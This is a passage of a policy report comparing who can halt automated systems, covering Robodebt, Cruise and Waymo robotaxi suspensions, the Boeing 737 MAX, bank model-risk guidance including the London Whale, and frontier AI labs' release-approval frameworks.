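In May 2020, the government promised to refund or cancel every debt that relied on averaging, after the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose a class action. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney puts the total repaid or written off at $1.751 billion.

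The class action, on behalf of about 648,000 people, settled in November 2020 on the day the trial was due to begin. The government agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Claimants later appealed, arguing that this was too little, and the government settled again in September 2025 for a further $475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. Carney puts the total, including legal and other costs, at about $2.4 billion, more than the original package was meant to save.

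The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. It found that the departments sometimes reviewed the individual case after a death but never reviewed the system as a whole.

### The missing trigger

Australia had independent adjudicators with enough evidence to decide cases correctly. But it had no trigger like the hospital's three-complaint rule, so even two hundred rulings created no duty to halt the scheme.

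A strict trigger carries risks. Tribunal members can disagree or be wrong, and officials had long complained that tribunal decisions were inconsistent. If a single ruling in a private hearing could freeze a national programme, one mistaken member could delay payments to many people. Halting can also be expensive. In Britain, adverse findings exposed a similar problem with how Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, treats irregular earnings, but the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

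A milder rule would have been enough for Robodebt. After several rulings on the same point, the department could have been given three months to appeal or suspend averaging. An appeal would have produced a public decision from a higher body, perhaps by the end of 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the judge who approved the first class action settlement, who said the government could have avoided the hardship if it had "paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or challenged them in court.

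### The new tribunal

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024, with powers that respond directly to Robodebt. Its president must tell ministers, departments and a revived advisory body, the Administrative Review Council, about systemic problems that appear in its cases. A department then has three months to report to the council on what it has done, and the council publishes the outcome. The tribunal can also publish anonymised reasons for its decisions and send important cases to a senior panel whose rulings other members must take into account.

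An early test was fairly encouraging. When a person's work fortnight overlapped two benefit fortnights, Centrelink's computers misallocated the earnings, causing at least 100,000 wrong payments. A senior panel of the old tribunal ruled on the problem in 2024, and Carney judges that the department then paused recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly. That December, the new tribunal's president made the problem the first formal referral, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. The Federal Court later disagreed with the panel about how to correct the errors, which is another argument for a rule that lets a department appeal.

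The tribunal neither detected nor referred a problem with another system. In April 2022 Parliament made it discretionary to cancel the payments of unemployed people who missed certain requirements, but the employment department's software kept cancelling them as if it were mandatory. Officials took ten months to pause the penalties after they recognised the problem.

Carney thinks the reforms do much more for individuals than for the system as a whole. A referral obliges a department to report but not to stop what it is doing. The tribunal can also refer only the problems that reach it, which is a serious limit if only one bad decision in 2,000 does reach it. By the end of July 2025 the tribunal had published only 104 social security decisions, although it had finalised more than 4,300 such cases by the end of June. Second-tier welfare hearings, which used to be public, are now private, so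 the public depends more on what the tribunal chooses to publish.

### Rules for automated decisions

The commission also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice or record their reasons for not doing so within three months. Under that rule, someone would have had to explain the abandoned Clayton Utz draft by November 2018. The commission wanted departments to explain their automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the underlying rules and algorithms. In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. It rejected a further proposal to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, although that secrecy had helped to hide how Robodebt worked.

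Progress on regulating automation has been slow. The government consulted on a legal framework in November 2024 and promised in July 2026 to develop one, but has given little detail. From 10 December 2026, amended privacy law will require organisations to disclose when they use personal information in significant automated decisions, but not to explain how the system reaches them. In March 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney argued that growing use of AI made a legislated framework "increasingly urgent" (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

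Carney also objects to rules that give stronger protection only to systems officials classify as high-risk. The misallocated earnings usually caused small errors each fortnight, which an official might have called low-risk, but these added up to large debts. The objection rightly applies to proportional documentation too, because a department that set the depth of its records by the size of a typical error would have kept thin records on Robodebt. It would do better to estimate the total harm to everyone affected, including how long an error could continue before anyone noticed.

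Besides the framework, the commission suggested a public body to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness and bias. It could find a faulty method without waiting for a victim to appeal. But the recommendation does not include a power to halt anything, so the body might depend on the department to act on its findings, as the Ombudsman did in 2017. Carney wants a regulator that can enforce its decisions, but the government has not created one.

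## Cruise robotaxis: a regulator suspends a permit

California, unlike Australia, had a regulator that could order an automated system to stop. Companies need permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars on public roads, and the DMV can suspend a permit immediately. On 24 October 2023, it suspended both driverless permits held by Cruise, a San Francisco company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), because a Cruise robotaxi had dragged an injured woman along a street 22 days earlier.

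Cruise designed the cars' driving software and ran the taxi service, so it was both developer and deployer. It had charged passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022.

### The crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into a crosswalk in central San Francisco against a red light. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit the woman and stopped.

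The car then moved off with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped. Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and pulled the car forward to get it out of traffic. That makes sense after a glancing blow, but not with a person trapped under the car.

The most detailed account is a review that Cruise (2024) and GM commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers. According to the review, the police let Cruise take the car back to its own premises instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. The complete 45-second recording from nine cameras was still in the car's data, and Cruise staff received a link to it at 6:28 the next morning.

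### Three regulators and a city

Three agencies had some authority over Cruise. The DMV decided which driverless vehicles could use California's roads, and where. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licensed the taxi service. This division still applies. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a passenger safety plan from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, for a vehicle and an enlarged service area that the DMV had approved. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, issues no permits for ordinary cars or robotaxis, but it can investigate defects and order nationwide recalls, which for robotaxis are often software updates.

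San Francisco could not suspend the service itself. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before robotaxis expanded. The CPUC approved round-the-clock commercial service in August 2023 anyway. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck.

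The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, with no more than 50 cars on the road during the day (Dnistran, 2023, *Cruise To Reduce Robotaxi Fleet By 50% In SF*). Cruise agreed. The DMV needed that agreement because its only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

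### What Cruise told each authority

More than 100 Cruise employees, including some of those who gave the briefings, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", assuming that officials would ask questions. Nobody at Cruise described the dragging to the regulators that day.

| Authority | What it learned from Cruise | What it could stop |
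|---|---|---|
| DMV | A video on 3 October whose content is disputed; the full video by 13 October | All driverless cars on California's public roads |
| CPUC | No description of the dragging on 3 October; Cruise staff say it declined to watch the full video | Passenger service in California |
| NHTSA | A video call with connection trouble, then a copy of the full video within hours | Defective vehicles anywhere in the country, through a recall |
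| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, on 3 October | At most, a single car at the scene |

The DMV and Cruise disagree about what video Cruise showed at their meeting. In its order on Cruise's testing permit, the California DMV (2023) stated that the video ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the car's later movement from another government agency. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the whole video. The lawyers thought the evidence favoured the employees' account, but they also thought a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. A forensic search could not determine which video Cruise had played.

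Quinn Emanuel's review is weak evidence of what officials saw, because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. Its findings against the company are stronger evidence. The lawyers described Cruise's leaders as "fixated" on correcting early news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. During the night, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, made a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. A vice president asked for another that ended as she landed in front of the Cruise car. The lawyers found no sign that regulators saw either clip, but reporters received one that stopped just before the Cruise car hit her.

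The dispute about the video matters less than it might seem, because even if the DMV's screen had worked perfectly, officials would have had to spot the dragging in one of nine small pictures without anyone telling them to look for it.

### The suspension

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, the DMV normally had to give 30 days' written notice before suspending a deployment permit. It could skip the notice when there was an unreasonable risk to public safety, and it did so here.

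The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave four grounds for suspending the two permits, one for commercial service and one for driverless testing:

- The cars were not safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented safety information.
- An act or omission by Cruise had made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- Cruise was engaging in a practice that required immediate suspension for safety.

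Cruise's silence was therefore a separate reason for the halt. The DMV reasoned that the omission had made it harder to assess the cars in time. The power to suspend a permit for withholding information is useful to any regulator that depends on a developer's account, because a company that hides a fault then risks its permit even if the fault is easy to repair.

Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver behind the wheel. It had 60 days to demand a hearing on the suspended testing permit before the DMV's director or a representative, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. The same department investigated Cruise, imposed the suspension and would have heard Cruise's objection. *Withrow v. Larkin* generally allows that combination, and the DMV, unlike Cruise, did not earn money from robotaxi rides.

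The suspension had no end date. To return, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies, and the DMV would decide whether the evidence was good enough. Neither the order nor the statement required independent validation. The only earlier case in the Assembly's briefing was from October 2021, when a rounding error shut down the driving system of a Pony.ai test car, which then hit a road divider and a sign. NHTSA was satisfied with the company's corrected code. The DMV let Pony.ai return by late 2022, but only with a safety driver in the car.

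Cruise never got its driverless permits back. It paused driverless service across the United States two days after the order and recalled 950 cars that November to change how they behaved after a crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

### Why the halt took 22 days

The missing video explains only part of the delay. The DMV had the full recording by 13 October, ten days after the first briefing, and then took another eleven days to act. It met Cruise again on 13 and 16 October. It presumably spent some of that time working out what had happened. The DMV may also have hesitated because suspension would close the whole driverless service, and it had no milder order to give.

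The first ten days are more troubling because other public bodies already had the evidence. San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies had discussed the dragging with Cruise on 3 October, and NHTSA had a copy of the video that day. The DMV, which could take the cars off the road, didn't know about the dragging. Throughout those ten days, Cruise kept running cars that might have done the same thing again.

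The reporting rules were looser for cars that carried paying passengers. According to the California State Assembly briefing, companies had to send the DMV crash reports for cars on a testing permit but not for cars on a deployment permit, although the DMV received crash data in practice. The car in this crash was on a deployment permit.

Requiring every agency to pass evidence of serious harm to whoever can order a halt would have been a simple remedy, and would have saved up to ten days in this case. The regulator would still have needed direct access to the car's data, because the other agencies had also learned about the dragging from Cruise.

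### The settlements

Cruise later settled with two regulators and federal prosecutors. The CPUC had accused it of withholding information and misleading the public. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000. The CPUC eventually approved a penalty of $112,500.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its first written reports on the crash had left out the dragging. It also accepted extra reporting duties for at least two years. That November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a charge and later drop it if the company complies.

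The admission undercuts the most favourable finding in Cruise's review, that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Quinn Emanuel had warned that its findings might change, but anyone who relied on the company's own review in January 2024 would have judged Cruise too favourably.

The three payments total about $2.1 million, which is trivial compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, which suggests that the DMV's power to halt operations was also its best way to make companies tell the truth.

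### California's rules since April 2026

The DMV can now issue milder orders than a suspension. Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it can limit a company's fleet size, operating area, speed and hours, restrict the weather its cars drive in, or require a person in the car. A company that wants a restriction lifted must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. These powers would have let the DMV order the fleet cut that it had to negotiate with Cruise in August 2023.

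Getting a permit is harder too. For ordinary passenger cars, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before starting commercial service. It must also submit a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.8* allows the department to consult outside experts when it reviews the safety case but doesn't require it to.

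Companies must now also report crashes to the DMV under every type of permit, as well as cars that get stuck in traffic. The DMV previously heard about stuck cars from social media and the news.

The DMV still depends partly on companies for information about their own cars. When a robotaxi breaks a traffic law, a police officer can now issue a notice of noncompliance and leave it with the car's papers. The company then has 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police need not send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may learn of a notice only from the company it concerns. The new rules also still define the cars' data recorder as a device that stores the 30 seconds before a collision. A recorder that did only this would have missed the dragging, which happened after the collision.

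City officials have also gained a limited power to halt robotaxis. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, once waiting on hold for 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Local emergency officials can now declare an area closed to robotaxis, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

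### Waymo's freeway restriction

The DMV used its graduated powers against Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November, but the public did not learn of the order until 17 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety".

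That was six days after the Burlingame incident, compared with 22 days for Cruise, and nobody had been hurt. The narrower power may have made it easier to act quickly. But the DMV also already knew about the problem, and video of the Interstate 280 incident had spread widely, so the two cases cannot show how much difference the new rules made.

A freeway ban also harms the public less than a full suspension. Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, taking them off every street would push some passengers into more dangerous cars. The DMV's order let Waymo keep serving surface streets and still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

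The order covered only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Cruise had also stopped nationwide after a state order. Similarly, Perez writes that Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026 after a US order that covered only foreign nationals.

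The weak point was Waymo's previous return to service. After Waymo cars drove into construction zones in May 2026, the company paused freeway rides and the DMV imposed restrictions and corrective measures. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reported that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June. The company resumed freeway service later in the year. Whatever evidence supported that decision did not predict how the cars would behave in November. This time the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Tests on staged roadworks, run by someone other than Waymo, would provide better proof than the company's own data.

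### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on builders' knowledge for much longer. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the agency's behalf.

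Supporters of this delegation argue that the builder's engineers know the aircraft best. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary endorsed the system in January 2020.

An inquiry by the House transportation committee was more critical that September. It found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, although the design assumed that pilots would react within four. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the inquiry found no evidence that they had told the agency. The problem was that the people with this information worked for Boeing rather than the FAA, not that they lacked expertise.

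The FAA was also slow to ground the MAX. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that an uncorrected fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March, Britain and the European Union on 12 March, and Canada and then the United States on 13 March. The FAA said it had been waiting for data that linked the two crashes, but the other regulators were right to act on less evidence.

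The MAX returned to US service only after the FAA set detailed conditions in November 2020. The new software had to compare readings from two sensors and could not push the nose down repeatedly. Airlines had to install it, change some wiring, test the sensors, fly each plane once without passengers and train pilots in a simulator. FAA staff, not Boeing's, would approve each newly built plane. European and Chinese regulators made their own decisions later.

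Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers, and must check the assumptions behind a new safety-critical feature before delegating that work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, and their managers may not interfere with the employees who represent the agency.

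## Bank model rules: independent validators and documentation scaled to risk

US bank supervisors, like the FAA, rely on the companies they oversee to do much of the checking. Each bank tests its own financial models, but supervisors have long wanted independent validation, usually by a separate unit inside the bank.

The arrangement dates mainly from April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates. Banks use models to choose borrowers, value securities and estimate possible losses. The business unit that uses a model owns it and is responsible for its performance. Validators test the model,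 and internal auditors check that the validators do their job.

### What a validator tests

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the OCC, divides validation into three parts. For a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, the validator would first examine the design. Developers may have used data only from years when few people lost their jobs, so the model would underestimate defaults in a recession. The validator would also change the inputs slightly. If an extra $100 of annual income moved an applicant's estimated risk from 3 to 9 per cent, the model would be unstable.

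The second part, monitoring, begins when the bank starts using the model. Validators check the incoming data, look for unapproved changes to the code and compare the results with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's data. They also study overrides, cases where a loan officer rejects the model's output. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

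Finally, validators compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3 per cent chance of default, so the bank expected 300 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, and the total would almost always fall between 250 and 350. If 450 defaulted, the validator would have to find out whether the model was wrong or a recession had hit many borrowers at once.

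### Effective challenge

The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Validators have better incentives if they work separately from the developers and the bank pays them for the quality of their criticism. They need to know enough mathematics to follow the model, and to understand the business that uses it. Their influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the support of senior managers. The guidance suggests judging this influence by cases where validation changed a model or its use, which are better evidence than an organisation chart.

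Under the 2011 text, staff who control model risk also "should have the authority to restrict the use of models". If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use or allow it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies were fixed. It was to reject a model whose faults were too severe to fix. Control staff could let a model run temporarily before validation was complete, but only with safeguards such as a deadline. The bank was to review every model at least once a year and validate it again after a material change. The bank therefore held both the authority to halt a model and control over the conditions for its return.

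The guidance cautioned against relying on a model's users to criticise it, because they are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them". Within a year, JPMorgan Chase suffered large losses that illustrated the problem.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its London traders built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on the positions in 2012. The bank's own management task force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations each published a report the next year.

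The office measured its risk partly by value at risk (VaR), in this case the daily loss it expected to exceed on only five trading days in a hundred. In January 2012 the office's VaR rose above its $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit for four days. The office was already preparing a new VaR model that it considered more accurate. The model's developer worked in the office and had never built a VaR model before.

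The bank's Model Review Group, a separate unit, approved the new model at the end of January. The office's reported VaR immediately halved, from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their risk. They kept buying, and the portfolio's net size tripled over the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

The reviewers had only enough data for limited back-testing (comparing a model's forecasts with actual results), and they relied heavily on the office's own tests. They were also under pressure to finish quickly. They knew that the model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied figures between them by hand. They approved it on the understanding that the office would automate this work, but the office never finished.

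In one spreadsheet, the developer meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the change should have been 10/105, or 9.5 per cent, but the spreadsheet would have given 10/210, or 4.8 per cent. The task force thought this error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, though it could not say by how much. In May the bank withdrew the model and raised its figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

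The Model Review Group was formally independent, but it had too little evidence of its own, and a powerful business unit wanted a quick approval. The 2011 guidance already recommended testing an adjusted model alongside the original against actual results. At very little cost compared with the loss, JPMorgan could have required this test whenever a new model lowered the reported risk of a unit that was over its limit.

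Better validation might still not have prevented the loss. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers repeatedly raised the limits or ignored the breaches. The bank disclosed the January breach and the new model to its regulator, the OCC, in routine reports, but the OCC did not follow up. This one failure also cannot show how often internal validators succeed, because banks rarely publicise the bad models they reject.

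### The guidance in force in 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and enough standing to change a model. But it no longer says control staff should be able to restrict a model's use, and it drops the annual review. It also states that the quality of validation depends on rigour "rather than on organizational structure".

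Banks need not follow the guidance. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor control of models. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

There is a reasonable case for loosening the rules. A small bank with a few simple models does not need model controls as extensive as JPMorgan's, and those controls did not prevent the London Whale losses. But the losses are a poor argument for removing the power to restrict a model. JPMorgan's reviewers needed more influence, and the new guidance lets each bank decide how much influence its reviewers have.

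The definition of a model is also narrower, and now excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Horizon and Robodebt did harm despite their simplicity, but both would probably have fallen outside the guidance if a bank had run them, because Horizon was accounting software and Robodebt's central step was division.

### Two models and two files

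The 2026 guidance scales a bank's effort to a model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's business, measured for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. If a bank judges a model immaterial on these grounds, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and note what would make it material later.

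Suppose a bank has one model that forecasts how many customers will answer a mailing about savings accounts, and another that decides which applicants get a personal loan. The mailing costs $300,000 a year and the loans total $2 billion. Neither version of the guidance sets out a fixed checklist, but a bank that combined the 2026 approach to materiality with the more detailed 2011 advice might keep these files:

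| Part of the file | Marketing forecast (low tier) | Credit-decision model (high tier) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Purpose, owner, inputs and date of last update | The same, plus restrictions on use, exceptions to policy, names of developers and validators, and validation dates |
| Development record | A page on the method and data | Data sources, assumptions, rejected alternatives, test results and known weaknesses, in enough detail for a newcomer to follow |
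| Validation | A note on why the bank rated the model immaterial | An independent report before first use, covering design, sensitivity and back-testing |
| Records in use | Forecast and actual replies for each mailing | Predicted and actual defaults, overrides with reasons, code changes, and problems with their fixes |
| Next review | When the bank changes how it uses the model | Within a year, or sooner after a material change |

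The low-tier file should also state what event would move the model up a tier. If the marketing team started using the model's forecast to decide which customers to offer cheaper loans, the original page of notes would no longer be enough.

Materiality has a serious weakness as a guide to documentation because it measures how important a model is to the bank. The 2011 guidance defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to the bank's reputation, but the 2026 version covers only "adverse financial consequences". A model that wrongly refused 500 small loans a year might barely affect the bank's finances while doing the applicants great harm. Carney's objection to official risk ratings in Australia also applies here.

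Even the thicker file might not settle an individual dispute. It would show how often the credit model errs, but a woman refused a loan would need to know what data the model used about her, which version scored her and whether a loan officer intervened. Neither version of the guidance calls for a record of every decision. The 2011 text lists developers, users, control staff and supervisors among the people documentation serves, but not customers. US lending law separately entitles refused applicants to reasons, and the EU AI Act makes technical documentation a legal duty for high-risk systems. In April 2026 the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

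### Generative AI and agents

The 2026 guidance still applies to older machine learning, such as conventional credit models. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can act on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose controls for these systems under their general risk management.

American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the exclusion. It accepted that the old framework did not suit large language models but objected to removing it without a replacement. It also doubted that calling a text "guidance" settles how examiners will use it. Congress's audit office, the GAO, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite its label. The agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, but the request was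 still being planned in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had already begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI in September. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks.

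On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses a recent presidential order's term for artificial intelligence, which includes fairly ordinary software. In the framework, the OCC suggests stronger controls, including more independent validation, for systems whose failure would have worse consequences. It observes that a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026). It is clearly better to rate systems by what they can do than by how complicated they are.

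The framework is much less definite about who can stop a system. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may" document the circumstances that require suspension and "may" test its arrangements for suspending the more consequential systems. It can also adapt how independent its validators are. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, so a bank could deploy an AI agent without naming anyone outside the business unit who can switch it off.

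### When review committees are too slow

Some banks have had the opposite problem. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, March 2026), a briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, describes a global financial firm under the pseudonym FinCo. It draws on 2025 interviews with 17 of the firm's leaders.

After generative AI tools became popular in late 2022, FinCo's employees started using them without permission to draft client messages and summarise reports. The firm responded by writing a comprehensive AI policy, which took almost a year, involved hundreds of people and was out of date by the time they finished. FinCo also set up regional committees that met monthly to review low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee that reviewed high-risk proposals once a quarter.

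FinCo built its own secure chatbot platform, which blocked outbound internet traffic, masked personal information and logged conversations. But employees needed approval from both the legal team and a review committee before they could use it. Approval for one prototype agent took six months, even though the agent used no sensitive data. Many frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and unauthorised use became more widespread than before the reforms. The board eventually ordered a redesign.

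The researchers propose "minimum viable governance", the least oversight that still manages risk effectively. In their best example, another heavily regulated organisation used a short form to sort its projects into three risk tiers. High-risk projects still went to a full committee. Medium-risk projects could go ahead on platforms with built-in controls, and low-risk projects could start with approved tools. The organisation periodically checked whether any project had become riskier.

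This evidence about how people respond to delay is useful but fairly thin. The account of FinCo is based on its leaders' recollections, and the briefing gives no count of unauthorised use before or after the committees. The centre's funders include large companies, such as JPMorgan Chase, that might welcome lighter oversight. The briefing also reports that organisations with well-developed minimal policies made complex decisions in half the time, but better-run organisations may be more likely to adopt such policies.

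One of its other recommendations conflicts with effective challenge. At a different financial firm, a risk officer joined the project teams from the first day and attended all their operations meetings. The platform team later passed a full audit with no findings. Such an officer learns about problems early, but may find it harder to reject a system after months of helping to build it. The firm would still need a validator from outside the team for anything important.

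### Fewer approvals, not fewer logs

An obvious objection to minimum viable governance is that thin records leave an adjudicator with nothing to examine. The MIT researchers partly agree, and they treat gaps in audit trails as a sign that governance has become too weak. In *Balance AI innovation and risk with ‘minimum viable governance’*, a summary for MIT's business school, Burnham adds that too little governance brings "a lack of accountability for AI-driven decisions".

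But the reply doesn't distinguish records from approvals. FinCo's employees had to wait for committees, and nothing in the briefing suggests that logging slowed them down. The firm's secure platform recorded conversations automatically, while an employee who pasted a client's details into an unapproved chatbot probably left no record that FinCo could use. The committees drove people away from the platform, which reduced the evidence available for any later dispute.

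A healthcare organisation in the same research automatically logs every interaction with its language models. This takes employees almost no time and preserves what an adjudicator needs to reconstruct an answer. A bank could therefore let low-risk projects start without a committee and still log them completely. Someone other than the project team should hold the logs. People in a dispute also need a way to obtain the relevant entries, since Fujitsu's records were of little use while the Post Office controlled access to them.

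Automatic logs cannot replace the whole file for a credit-decision model. A log can show when the model refused an applicant and which data it used, but not why the bank thought the model was fit to judge her, what the validators objected to, or who overruled them. People have to write that part, and some delay is justified for a system that decides who gets a loan.

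## OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind: halt decisions inside the company that builds the model

In most cases, the company that builds a model decides whether to keep training it and when to release it. American developers of frontier models have no supervisor comparable to the examiner who may ask a bank to explain why it keeps a doubtful model in use. Perez points out that Congress has passed no law on who may halt an AI system. State AI laws require reports and assessments but do not give anyone that power. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request, but it did so under voluntary agreements.

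OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are both developers and deployers, because they build models, sell access to them and use them for their own work. Each has published rules for approving a model that could do great harm.

### Who approves a release

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | Staff who report on the model's abilities and safeguards | Staff who write a safety case |
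| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal review councils |
| Who can overrule them | A committee of the controlling nonprofit's board | The board | Google's management |
| To whom that body answers | A charitable mission, which two attorneys general police | Shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Alphabet, Google's parent company |

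OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. If OpenAI's staff find that a model reaches the High threshold, the company may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If the model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

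OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation and can also decide without waiting for the group, so the group has no authority to order a halt. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decision.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

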